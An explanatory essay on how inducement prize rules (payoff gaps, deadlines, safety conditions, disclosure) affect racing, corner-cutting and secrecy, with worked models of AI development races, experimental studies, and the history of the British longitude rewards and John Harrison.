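# How the design of inducement prizes affects racing, corner-cutting and secrecy, and what this means for AI incentives

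## Inducement prizes and how their rules could reward haste or secrecy

An inducement prize is a reward promised in advance to whoever achieves a stated goal. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards an achievement afterwards and doesn't set a target. The British Parliament offered an inducement prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Governments, newspapers, companies and foundations have since offered them for long-distance flights, private spacecraft, driverless vehicles and better film recommendations. The British government recently used one, the Manchester Prize, to encourage work on AI.

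Among the large prizes ($100,000 or more) that the consultancy McKinsey examined, inducement prizes made up 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% by 2007, according to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) for the research group Rethink Priorities. Itad's *Ideas to Impact Literature review* (2019) found little agreement on what an inducement prize is beyond a very broad definition, so studies of "prizes" often cover quite different arrangements.

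### Paying for results

Grants are push funding, which pays for work in advance, while prizes are pull funding, which pays for results. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) points out that grant applicants have a reason to exaggerate their prospects, because the grant-maker has to choose a researcher and pays even if the research fails. A prize sponsor names the goal, leaves the method open and pays only for success, so the contestants bear the cost of failure. Most of them must also find their own funding, and a team running out of money has a reason to cut back on testing even if it has no rivals.

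Patents also reward results, but they do so through the market. The inventor gets a temporary monopoly and earns whatever buyers will pay. Economists first treated prizes as a replacement for patents, with the winning invention passing into the public domain. Most modern sponsors let the winner keep the patent as well as the cash, which makes winning more valuable and gives inventors a reason to keep their inventions secret until they file a patent application.

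Sponsors can divide the prize money in several ways. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested two of them in one software contest in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*. According to the General Services Administration's guide *Prize competitions*, agencies running larger US federal contests may choose winners at the end of each phase.

| Reward structure | Who receives what | Example |
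|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all prize, first to the goal | The first contestant to reach the goal takes the whole purse | The Ansari XPRIZE: $10 million for the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to suborbital space twice in two weeks |
| Winner-take-all prize, best at a deadline | The top-ranked contestant on a set date takes the whole purse | One half of the contest run by Graff Zivin and Lyons: $15,000 for the best proposal |
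| Milestone prize | A contestant earns a payment for reaching a stated intermediate step | A federal contest with winners at the end of each phase |
| Shared reward | Several contestants who succeed or rank highly divide the money | The other half of the same software contest: $15,000 split among the ten best proposals |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | Suppliers earn money from a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that meets a set standard | A $1.5 billion promise in 2007 to subsidise pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries |

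Of the two winner-take-all forms, paying the first contestant to reach the goal favours speed, while paying the best entry at a deadline favours quality and novelty but makes judging harder, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a literature survey by Challenge Works, a British organisation that runs prizes. In a best-at-a-deadline contest, finishing a month early earns nothing extra. An AMC, by contrast, usually pays per unit sold. Under the 2007 vaccine commitment, a firm that promised to supply a tenth of the expected annual need secured a tenth of the fund, so a second supplier could still earn a good deal.

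### Racing, corner-cutting and secrecy

Racing means working faster because a rival might finish first. Corner-cutting means skipping tests, safeguards or quality checks to save time or money. Secrecy means withholding methods, results or failures from rivals, the sponsor or the public.

Racing, corner-cutting and secrecy can each occur without the others, though people often conflate them. A team can race by hiring more engineers and still complete every test. A contestant with no rivals can skip tests because its money is nearly gone. A team in a hurry can publish its code every week. An inventor can work slowly for decades without showing anyone the design.

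The standard economic argument is that prizes encourage secrecy by making contestants rivals. In a 1983 paper that Challenge Works summarises, the economist Brian Wright argued that teams chasing one large reward tend to duplicate each other's work and conceal interim findings, and that their combined spending can exceed the value of the solution. The historian Zorina Khan, who has studied prizes across three centuries, also argues that secrecy in most prize systems slowed the spread of useful knowledge. Contestants who fear that their ideas will be exploited have reason to hide work from the sponsor as well as from competitors. Some contestants on the problem-solving site InnoCentive reported this fear about whoever received their ideas, in a survey that Kudymowa and colleagues describe.

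More competitors do not always make contestants try harder. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, whose study Challenge Works also summarises, examined 9,661 software contests and found that average performance fell as the number of competitors rose, presumably because each had less chance of winning and so made less effort. When the problem was highly uncertain, however, the best entry improved as more people competed.

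### Six features of a prize's rules

Whether a prize encourages any of this depends on its rules and on what surrounds them. Six features matter most.

The payoff gap is the difference between what first and second place receive, counting money, prestige and later business. It can be far larger than the purse. Challenge Works puts the Ansari X Prize winner's contract with Virgin Galactic at $250 million, 25 times the purse. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) observed that for some firms the purse may hardly matter next to market profits and publicity. A sponsor who splits the purse evenly may therefore leave most of the gap in place.

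A deadline can lead to corner-cutting even without racing, because it can hurry a contestant who has no competitors. The National Research Council generally preferred contests with an end date, though it thought the lead time could be long for an ambitious goal. It also recommended awarding the prize to the first team that achieved the goal rather than the first to report it, and noted that contestants might then have to document their progress in a prescribed way.

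A safety condition is a safety test that a contestant must pass before competing or being paid. A test at entry can prevent a dangerous attempt, but a test at payment can only deter one, because it comes after the attempt. Sponsors have reasons to keep these conditions light, since prizes are meant to attract outsiders, and paperwork would put them off. The National Research Council proposed that teams declare their intent to follow all applicable regulations, warned against "excessive red tape", and saw no general need to check teams' competence in advance.

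The disclosure rule sets what contestants must reveal, to whom and when. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, tested such rules by dividing 733 people into matched groups in a bioinformatics contest. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the published study, disclosure during the work steered people efficiently towards improving known approaches, but it reduced experimentation and narrowed the search. A sponsor who wants many independent attempts may therefore have a sound reason to delay disclosure.

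A prize's rules help decide who bears the harm of an accident. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* (2018) requires registered contestants to assume all risks, including death, and to waive claims against the federal government even for negligence, though not for wilful misconduct. They must also carry insurance or show they can pay for harm to third parties, unless the agency waives that requirement. Contestants who bear their own losses have a strong reason to be careful, but the waiver of claims gives the sponsor less reason to write careful rules, and uninsured bystanders may go uncompensated.

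The last feature is who judges, and by what measure. Judges in US federal contests must not have financial or family ties to a contestant. The National Research Council favoured objectively measured outcomes over expert opinion because they leave less room for influence and dispute. But Galasso, Mitchell and Virag show, in a model that Challenge Works summarises, that contestants who can earn only the prize will rationally neglect whatever the rules do not measure, such as usability. Letting them keep the patent corrects this in the model, because buyers pay for the unmeasured qualities. Where the rules do not test for safety, it is one of those qualities, and the correction will be weak if the people at risk are not the buyers.

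### Why it is hard to blame a prize

If a pilot dies attempting a prize flight, the rules may have led the pilot to leave early or skip a trial. The prize may instead have drawn the pilot into a feat that was dangerous under any rules, or the pilot might have flown without a prize. A prize that doubles the number of attempts can double the deaths without making any single attempt more reckless. The prize caused those extra deaths, but they are not evidence of corner-cutting, and a safety condition strict enough to prevent them might have to forbid the attempt altogether.

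These cases are hard to sort out, partly because sponsors choose the goals, and they tend to choose feats that can be stated clearly but that nobody yet knows how to perform. Many such feats are dangerous. Four of the eight entries in *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a dataset from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, are aviation prizes. Comparing prize flights with ordinary flights of the same period would mostly measure how difficult the routes were.

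The sample is also skewed toward famous prizes. Five of the eight rows in that dataset list the outcome simply as "Awarded", whereas Khan found that most prizes offered in the 18th and 19th centuries were never awarded. Kudymowa and colleagues suspect a similar bias in modern research, because scholars are less likely to study a prize that drew little attention. A list of celebrated winners will miss contests that faded after an accident, and one drawn from notorious disasters would over-represent accidents.

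Contestants may also race for reasons other than the prize money. The 26 teams in the Ansari contest together spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million. Each team spent nearly $4 million on average, while an equal share of the prize would have been less than $400,000. Either the teams badly overrated their chances or they wanted something besides the cash. Luciano Kay, who studied the contest, found that publicity, credibility and the prospect of a market often mattered more than the money. If so, some of the hurry might have existed without the prize money. But Kay also found that the money was essential for attracting the attention that made winning prestigious, so its effect on the race can't be cleanly separated from that of the other motives.

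Researchers would learn more by comparing a prize with the same activity without one, in the same years and with similar equipment, or by keeping the prize constant and varying its rules. Graff Zivin and Lyons varied the rules by randomly assigning contestants to a single prize or a shared one. The contestants proposed software to help small clinics in Mexico share equipment. The single prize produced more novel proposals, particularly from teams, and average output did not fall. It encouraged contestants to take more creative risks, but the study did not measure safety. The results show that the way a purse is divided can change how people work, but they cannot show that a winner-take-all prize makes a test pilot less careful.

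For most historical contests neither comparison exists, and the next best evidence is timing. The rules are a plausible cause if a team dropped a planned test just after a rival announced a date, or just before a deadline, but not if the team had always worked without such tests.

### Whether prizes work at all

There is little evidence on whether inducement prizes produce innovation that would not otherwise have happened. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect on innovation itself. In that study, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined about 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries at the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. In one of their estimates, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. The effect persisted in prize categories that the Society rotated on a fixed schedule, which makes it less likely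 that the judges were merely following fashionable subjects. Medals also had a larger effect than monetary prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of the result but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply well to modern prizes.

Other findings concern intermediate effects. Participants in a 2005 US contest for driverless vehicles went on to work with 31% more co-authors a year than comparable researchers. Large prizes also attract outside money. The reviewers' best guess, based on figures they had not vetted, is two to ten times the prize money. They had medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation, and advised using them selectively, when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is unknown, or when markets fail. Khan is more sceptical and calls the historical record "a cautionary tale". Challenge Works, which has reason to favour prizes, still reported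 in 2026 a lack of robust evidence on their effects.

There is much less evidence on safety. Kudymowa and colleagues list four risks of prizes: excluding some participants, exploiting contestants' ideas, duplicating effort, and widening imbalances of power. They do not list accidents. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours compiling a dataset of prizes, which it marked as incomplete. It recorded each prize's terms, winner and timing and looked for other notable consequences, but had no column for injuries or deaths. According to the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Nesta, the British foundation from which Challenge Works grew, told a workshop that it judges a prize by whether it produced a solution, made innovators more capable, and changed the wider field. Because these sources did not count accidents, the lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that contests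 were safe. US law requires contestants in federal prize competitions to accept the risk of death. Congress also requires a report every two years on the competitions' goals, purses, methods, resources and results, but the report does not have to cover accidents.

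## How the gap between first and second place affects safety and disclosure

The argument that a large payoff gap makes contestants careless rests mainly on theoretical models, because studies of prizes have rarely counted accidents. A model can show how a rule might change behaviour when everything else stays the same, but not how large the effect is in practice. Economists have also run a few experiments with real contestants, but most measured effort or originality, not safety.

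### An illustration with two teams

The model in this example is only an illustration. Its numbers come from no real contest and serve to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two equally able teams compete for a purse of 10. Each chooses a level of haste, h, from 0 (it completes every test) to 1 (it skips them all). The team's chance of an accident equals h. Its chance of finishing first is ½ plus its own haste minus its rival's, so equally hasty teams have even chances, and a team that is hastier by 0.1 has a 60% chance. Haste costs the team 10h² in expenses such as overtime and breakages, which comes to 0.1 at h = 0.1 and 2.5 at h = 0.5.

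Let G be the payoff gap. Each team is sure of the second-place payment and competes for the extra G. Raising its haste h by 0.01 raises a team's chance of finishing first by 0.01, which is worth 0.01 × G. It also raises the team's costs by about 0.01 × 20h, because the slope of 10h² is 20h. The team keeps adding haste until the gain equals the cost, at G = 20h, or h = G/20. This formula doesn't include the rival's haste, so each team's best choice is the same whatever the other does.

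If the winner takes the whole purse, the gap G is 10 and each team chooses h = 0.5. If the sponsor pays 6 to the winner and 4 to the runner-up, G is 2 and each team chooses h = 0.1. The sponsor spends 10 either way, but the chance that a given team has an accident falls from 50% to 10%.

The haste doesn't help either team, because both hurry equally and each still wins half the time. Under winner-take-all, a team expects 5 from the purse and spends 2.5 on haste, so it keeps 2.5. Under the split, it keeps 4.9. Both teams would prefer an agreement to slow down, but either could gain by breaking it.

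The sponsor could add a safety condition under which a team that has an accident forfeits its payment and the sponsor keeps the money. In a winner-take-all contest, a team then expects (1 − h) × 10 × its chance of finishing first, minus 10h². More haste improves its chance of winning, but a win is now worth only 10(1 − h) on average. More haste also makes the team more likely to forfeit its expected prize, which is 5 when the teams are level. The team stops adding haste where 10(1 − h) = 5 + 20h, which gives h = 1/6.

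With the 6–4 split, extra haste raises a team's chance of winning an additional 2, a gain worth 2(1 − h), but puts an expected payment of 5 at risk. The gain can never exceed 2, so the best choice is no haste. The condition works better with the split because a team that finishes second still has 4 to lose, whereas under winner-take-all it has no prize money to lose in an accident.

Suppose finishing first also brings an outside reward worth 4, such as fame or a contract, which the winner keeps even after an accident. Without the safety condition, the winner-take-all gap becomes 14 and haste rises to 14/20 = 0.7. With the condition, the team stops increasing haste where 10(1 − h) + 4 = 5 + 20h, so 9 = 30h and h = 0.3. Under the split, haste is 6/20 = 0.3 without the condition and 1/22 with it, from 2(1 − h) + 4 = 5 + 20h.

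| Reward | Haste with no safety condition | Haste if an accident forfeits the purse |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Split of 6 and 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Winner takes 10, plus an outside reward of 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Split of 6 and 4, plus an outside reward of 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A winner-take-all prize with a safety condition still leaves some haste, and the reward from outside the prize almost doubles it. The sponsor cannot split or withhold that outside reward, so where it is much larger than the prize money, as in the Ansari contest, changing how the prize money is paid would do little to reduce haste.

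The model leaves out entry, research effort and harm to bystanders. It fixes the number of teams at two, but in a real contest a smaller first prize might keep strong teams away, and a purse with several winners might attract more teams and so more attempts. Haste in the model only changes which team wins, whereas a large first prize in a real contest may also pay for useful work that a split purse would not. The 10h² term counts only the team's own loss, so the team has no reason in the model to avoid harming others.

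The model also assumes that the sponsor sees every accident. If it doesn't, forfeiture gives teams a reason to hide accidents, and they may do that instead of taking more care to prevent them.

### When an accident ruins everyone

In the two-team illustration, an accident hurts only the team that has it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite case, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and an accident is a disaster for all of them. In the model, the teams often aren't careful, even though nobody gains from a disaster.

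Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e, called "enmity", is the gap between the two. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

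In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

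Under the formula, more teams mean more danger here because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the disaster it would cause if it won. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A high μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more to who wins and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

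The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and once more for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
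| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a weak team that knows only its own capability becomes reckless because it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

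The other patterns in the model have exceptions. When both enmity and μ are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

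### What later models changed

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of their model but lets the chance of winning rise gradually with a competitor's lead. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes winning nearly certain.

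Races were usually more dangerous when they were more decisive, since cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning when luck matters more. Public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In one worked example, it became riskier once a lead worth a tenth of full safety gave more than about a 65% chance of winning. Below that point, public knowledge was safer, because competitors who saw that they were far apart competed less hard. The warning against openness therefore applies mainly to close races that a slight lead will decide.

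Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety choices affect the outcome. This matters for physical prizes because every contestant's flight in a prize competition can be dangerous, whereas in a race to build one AI, perhaps only the winner's system is. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's choices matter more, because each side bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

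Their historical examples fit the model, but they chose these as illustrations and did not test the model on a full set of races. One example shows how a competitor's unverifiable claims can speed up a race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

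A competitor that falls behind may still act cautiously. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over risky technologies, a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model, a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high and reduces it when hostility is low.

The results also depend on whether firms can adjust their choices over time. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once, while the two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adjust their speed continuously. Firms that are level can then both pause without a government order, as long as their technology is not too far ahead of what is known to be safe. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), hidden capabilities make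 such restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can watch its rival has some assurance that the rival is still pausing, which a model with a single choice cannot capture.

Gan also separated two reasons for racing that earlier models had combined. Companies race because there is a commercial prize for arriving early and because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In a calculation with three AI companies, the chance of catastrophe was 75% when they raced and 6% under a common speed rule. It was 12% when speed no longer affected who won the prize, and 33% when the prize remained but each company counted the whole danger from its own research. The prize therefore explains nearly all of the difference between racing and the common rule if its effect is removed first, but only about two-fifths if it is removed second. Because the two causes multiply each other, it makes little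 sense to ask how much of the danger is due to the prize alone. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so these figures are a worked scenario and not a forecast.

Safety rules that don't change the payoff gap may have only a limited effect. In the same calculations by Gan, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, partly because the companies also put more computing power into capability research.

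In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they slowed to the pace of the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team learns how strong its rivals are but cannot use their methods, and learning this can make a close race worse. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private. A late release restores part of the advantage of being first.

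### Sharing the money and hiding the results

In these racing models, someone always finishes. But the sponsor of an inducement prize often doesn't know whether the goal is possible, and contestants learn about that from one another's failures. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) worked out what a sponsor should do in that situation.

In Halac and colleagues' model, the sponsor wants one success and gains nothing from a second. The sponsor can give the whole purse to the first contestant to succeed or divide it equally among all who succeed by the deadline. It can also announce results as they come in or hide them until the end. Dividing the purse makes success less valuable, and hiding results makes contestants fear that someone has already won. Halac and colleagues proved that making only one of these changes never improves on a public winner-take-all contest,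 but making both sometimes does.

Numbers from a later laboratory test of the theory show why. Two contestants compete for a $40 purse, and each can make up to two attempts, which cost $6 each. The goal has an 80% chance of being possible, and if it is, each attempt has a 75% chance of success. The relevant case is a contestant whose first attempt has failed.

In a public winner-take-all contest, this contestant sees whether the rival failed too. If both fail, the chance that the goal is possible drops from 80% to 20%. Success is worth $25 on average rather than $40, because the rival may succeed in the same round and share the prize. A second attempt is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.75 × $25 = $3.75, which is less than the $6 it costs, so both contestants give up.

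If the sponsor hides the results and shares the purse, the contestant doesn't know whether the rival succeeded. There is a 37.5% chance that the rival did, which would mean that the goal is possible and another attempt is worth 0.75 × $20 = $15. There is a 62.5% chance that the rival failed, which would make the attempt worth $3.75, as before. On average the attempt is worth $7.97, so the contestant tries again.

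Neither hiding the results nor sharing the purse is enough alone. If the sponsor hides the results but gives the whole purse to the first to succeed, a rival's success leaves nothing to win, so a second attempt is worth only $2.34. If the sponsor shares the purse but announces the results, two contestants who have both failed find this out and give up. Only a contestant whose rival has already succeeded tries again, and the sponsor has no use for a second success.

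With these numbers, hiding and sharing together raise the chance of at least one success from 75% to 79.7%, close to the 80% ceiling. The sponsor gets this small improvement, but some attempts are wasted.

Halac and colleagues also showed that, in larger contests, hidden sharing is best if a contestant would carry on even after learning that every rival had succeeded. A public winner-take-all contest is best if news of a single rival's success would make a contestant stop. Between these cases, the sponsor should share the purse and stay silent until a certain number of contestants have succeeded. These results cover only contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. Hiding the results has no benefit if everyone knows that the goal is possible, or if the contestants use such different methods that one team's failure is no evidence about another's chances.

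How to divide the prize money and what to disclose are therefore separate choices, although the best answer to one may depend on the other. A sponsor can split the money to reduce racing without making contestants share their results, or require openness and still pay a single winner. Disclosure can also cover who has entered and how much they value winning. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, found that revealing this information reduces total investment in contests between individuals but can increase it in contests between groups.

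The model of Halac and colleagues leaves out accidents, and its advice would change if the contest were dangerous. Hidden sharing keeps contestants trying after the first success. Those extra attempts cost a little money in a software contest, but in a flying contest they could kill people. The argument for hiding results depends on contestants not knowing whether rivals have reached the goal, so it doesn't justify hiding accidents. A sponsor could keep successes secret and still require contestants to report a fire or a fault that others might repeat.

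### Laboratory and field tests of prize rules

Deck and Kimbrough (2017) ran the laboratory test, reported in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*. Their 56 subjects were mostly undergraduates in Alaska. To attempt an innovation, a subject drew a poker chip from a bag of 20. A green chip was a success and a black one a failure, and a subject who chose not to draw received $6. A die roll determined whether the bag held any green chips, and the experimenters varied how many it held if it did. Each subject made choices under all four combinations of a shared or undivided prize and public or hidden results.

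Hidden sharing encouraged the most attempts. When a draw from a good bag had a 75% chance of success, subjects who had failed once were about 60 percentage points more likely to try again under hidden sharing than under a public winner-take-all contest in which both contestants had failed. The theory predicts a difference in that direction. Subjects also copied one another, as predicted. When the results were public and the purse was shared, many paid for a second attempt after a rival had succeeded.

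Other choices did not fit the theory. Subjects often tried again in hidden winner-take-all contests, where a second attempt was never worth its cost to someone indifferent to risk. When the chance of success was 25%, the public winner-take-all contest should have produced more second attempts than hidden sharing, but Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. This second result is weak evidence against the theory, because by the theory's own formulas a second attempt cost $6 and was worth $6.06 in the public winner-take-all contest and $5.86 under hidden sharing. Few people would notice differences that small.

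Deck and Kimbrough concluded that hidden sharing may be the better choice in more situations than the theory suggests. The evidence is narrow. All subjects saw the contests in the same order, starting with hidden sharing, although they could go back and change their answers. Drawing a chip also takes no skill, so the experiment could not test whether contestants would work carelessly.

Graff Zivin and Lyons studied something closer to real innovation, a weekend software contest in Mexico that they ran with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. The 184 people who signed up entered as 39 teams and 93 individuals. Half of these 132 entrants competed for a single prize of $15,000. The other half competed for ten prizes, which started at $6,000 for first place and $3,000 for second and fell to $600 for each of the last six. The cash gap between first and second place was therefore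 $15,000 in one group and $3,000 in the other. Entrants had already chosen whether to work in a team, so the prize rules could not influence that choice, and the judges did not know which group a proposal came from.

With one prize, 33% of the entrants submitted a proposal, and with ten prizes 30% did. On a five-point scale for novelty, the single-prize proposals scored 3.2 and the ten-prize proposals scored 2.6. If the prize rules made no difference, a novelty gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. Overall quality was slightly higher with the single prize, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

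Teams scored 3.4 for novelty with one prize and 2.7 with ten, while individuals scored 2.9 and 2.5. But these comparisons use only 23 team proposals and 19 individual ones, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one among teams almost one time in ten. The study had about half the entrants planned. It gives some reason to think that a single prize encourages original ideas, but it is too small to establish that teams respond more strongly than individuals. Entrants in both groups said they would have preferred ten prizes.

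### Risky ideas and unsafe conduct

Graff Zivin and Lyons interpret the extra novelty as a sign of risk-taking, and entrants who were more comfortable with risk did respond more to the single prize. The risk was technical, since an entrant who tried an unusual idea might end the weekend with nothing to show for it. Unsafe conduct exposes the contestant or other people to harm. Either kind of risk can occur without the other, as when an engineer tests a radical design for years or a pilot takes off in a familiar aircraft without checking the fuel. A rule that encourages bold ideas therefore may or may not encourage people to skip safety checks.

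The software contest provides only weak evidence about corner-cutting. The judges also scored how well each proposal worked and how easy it was to use, and neither score differed clearly between the groups. With 42 proposals, the study could have missed a real decline. The judges did not look for security flaws or risks to patients, and a longer contest with physical equipment would have given entrants far more opportunity to cut corners. Researchers have measured how much quality suffers when scientists rush to publish protein structures, but those scientists compete for scientific credit rather than prize money.

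Domingos and Han tested unsafe conduct more directly in an online experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players played companies in a race and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development each round. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues describe the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reused them to test language models. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

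This penalty works like the forfeited purse in the two-team illustration and applies only to a player who has won a purse. A player who finished behind kept the points earned along the way, no matter how many unsafe choices they had made.

In a planned comparison, the researchers found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions, although a stronger penalty should have made players more careful. A later, unplanned analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, the player's own first move and whether the player was ahead or behind. The study's title points to falling behind as the main driver. If that is right, a safety condition may have the least effect on the contestants most likely to make unsafe choices, because people who expect to lose have little to forfeit.

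The experiment has limits as a guide to prizes. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in every round, whoever won, so some players may have chosen it for the immediate gain rather than to get ahead. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and players chose between labelled buttons, with no one in danger. The prize for finishing first was the same in every version, so the results cannot show whether a smaller payoff gap would have made players more careful.

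## The longitude rewards, 1714–1773

Modern sponsors of inducement prizes cite the British longitude rewards as a model more often than any other prize. Competitors showed little sign of haste, but the rewards led to a long dispute about secrecy. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that passed the sea trial Parliament had set, but the judges then withheld the full reward until he explained how the watch worked and other makers could copy it.

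### What Parliament promised

A ship's longitude is its east–west position. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for each degree a ship sails west. A sailor can work out the longitude from the difference between the local time, found from the sun, and the time at the home port. In 1714 no clock kept time at sea well enough for this method.

Another way to find longitude was the lunar-distance method, in which a navigator measures the angle between the moon and the sun or a star, then consults tables showing when that angle would occur at Greenwich. The measurement has to be very precise, because an error of a sixtieth of a degree puts the ship's longitude out by half a degree. Isaac Newton, who advised Parliament, said such methods were "true in the theory, but difficult to execute", as Anton Howes recounts in *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress,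 2022).

The Longitude Act of July 1714 offered three rewards, depending on accuracy. The last two columns below convert the accuracy limits into clock errors, using Harrison's figure of six weeks for a voyage to the West Indies.

| Reward | Largest error allowed | Equivalent clock error | Average error per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree, or 60 geographical miles | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
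| £15,000 | Two-thirds of a degree, or 40 miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | Half a degree, or 30 miles | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025). It was still less than half the cost of a large warship.

*Finding latitude in longitude* (Baker, 2014) describes the Act's other terms. The Act named 24 commissioners as judges. Half of a reward was due when they agreed that a method would protect ships within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The commissioners could also put up to £2,000 towards trials and give smaller rewards for useful methods that missed the targets.

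The Act promised the money to the "First Author or Authors" of a method, so its design was closest to a winner-take-all prize for the first to reach the goal. It had no deadline and no clear disclosure rule. It required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the later dispute centered on what those words meant.

### How the judges became funders

In 1737, Harrison became the first claimant to bring the commissioners together as a group. Howes describes them as having spent the previous 23 years individually rejecting more than a hundred poor proposals. The delay is less surprising given that the Act had not created a standing board. Claimants mostly approached the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society or the Admiralty, and some schemes were tested at sea without the commissioners' money. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025)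 argues that the Act prompted considerable activity in those two decades, much of it on ideas that people were already discussing before 1714.

Harrison was a self-taught country carpenter who had built unusually accurate clocks in the 1720s. He brought his first sea clock, now called H1, to London in 1735, and the navy tried it on a voyage to Lisbon the next year. On 30 June 1737 eight commissioners agreed to pay him £500, five times what the Astronomer Royal earned in a year. He would get half of it up front, and he promised a better clock within two years.

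Harrison's grants had reached £4,000 by 1760, according to *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017). That is about £174 a year over 23 years. Most of it was push funding, but the commissioners also paid for partial results. According to their minutes in the Cambridge Digital Library, they decided in 1762 that his watch had not yet met the Act's requirements but was "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public", and awarded him £2,500.

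By then the commissioners were becoming a permanent body, the Board of Longitude, with regular meetings and soon a paid secretary. A prize with one large payment at the end had turned into a mixture of grants, interim rewards and a final prize.

### Why Harrison did not hurry

Harrison finished his second clock within the promised two years, but he found a fundamental flaw in it and never sent it to trial. He began the third in 1740 and worked on it for 19 years, making many changes as tests showed that it would be hard to make as accurate as he wanted. In about 1751–52 he commissioned a pocket watch with a new kind of balance. It ran so well that he used the idea in a fourth timekeeper, the large watch known as H4, and in 1760 he asked for the official trial.

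The simplest explanation for this patience is that the earlier clocks weren't good enough. The Act paid for a measured result, so Harrison had little to gain by submitting a clock he expected to fail. A contestant with a doubtful machine may still gamble on an early trial if a rival is close to winning or time is running out. But Harrison was the only serious contender for 20 years, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, and the offer had no closing date.

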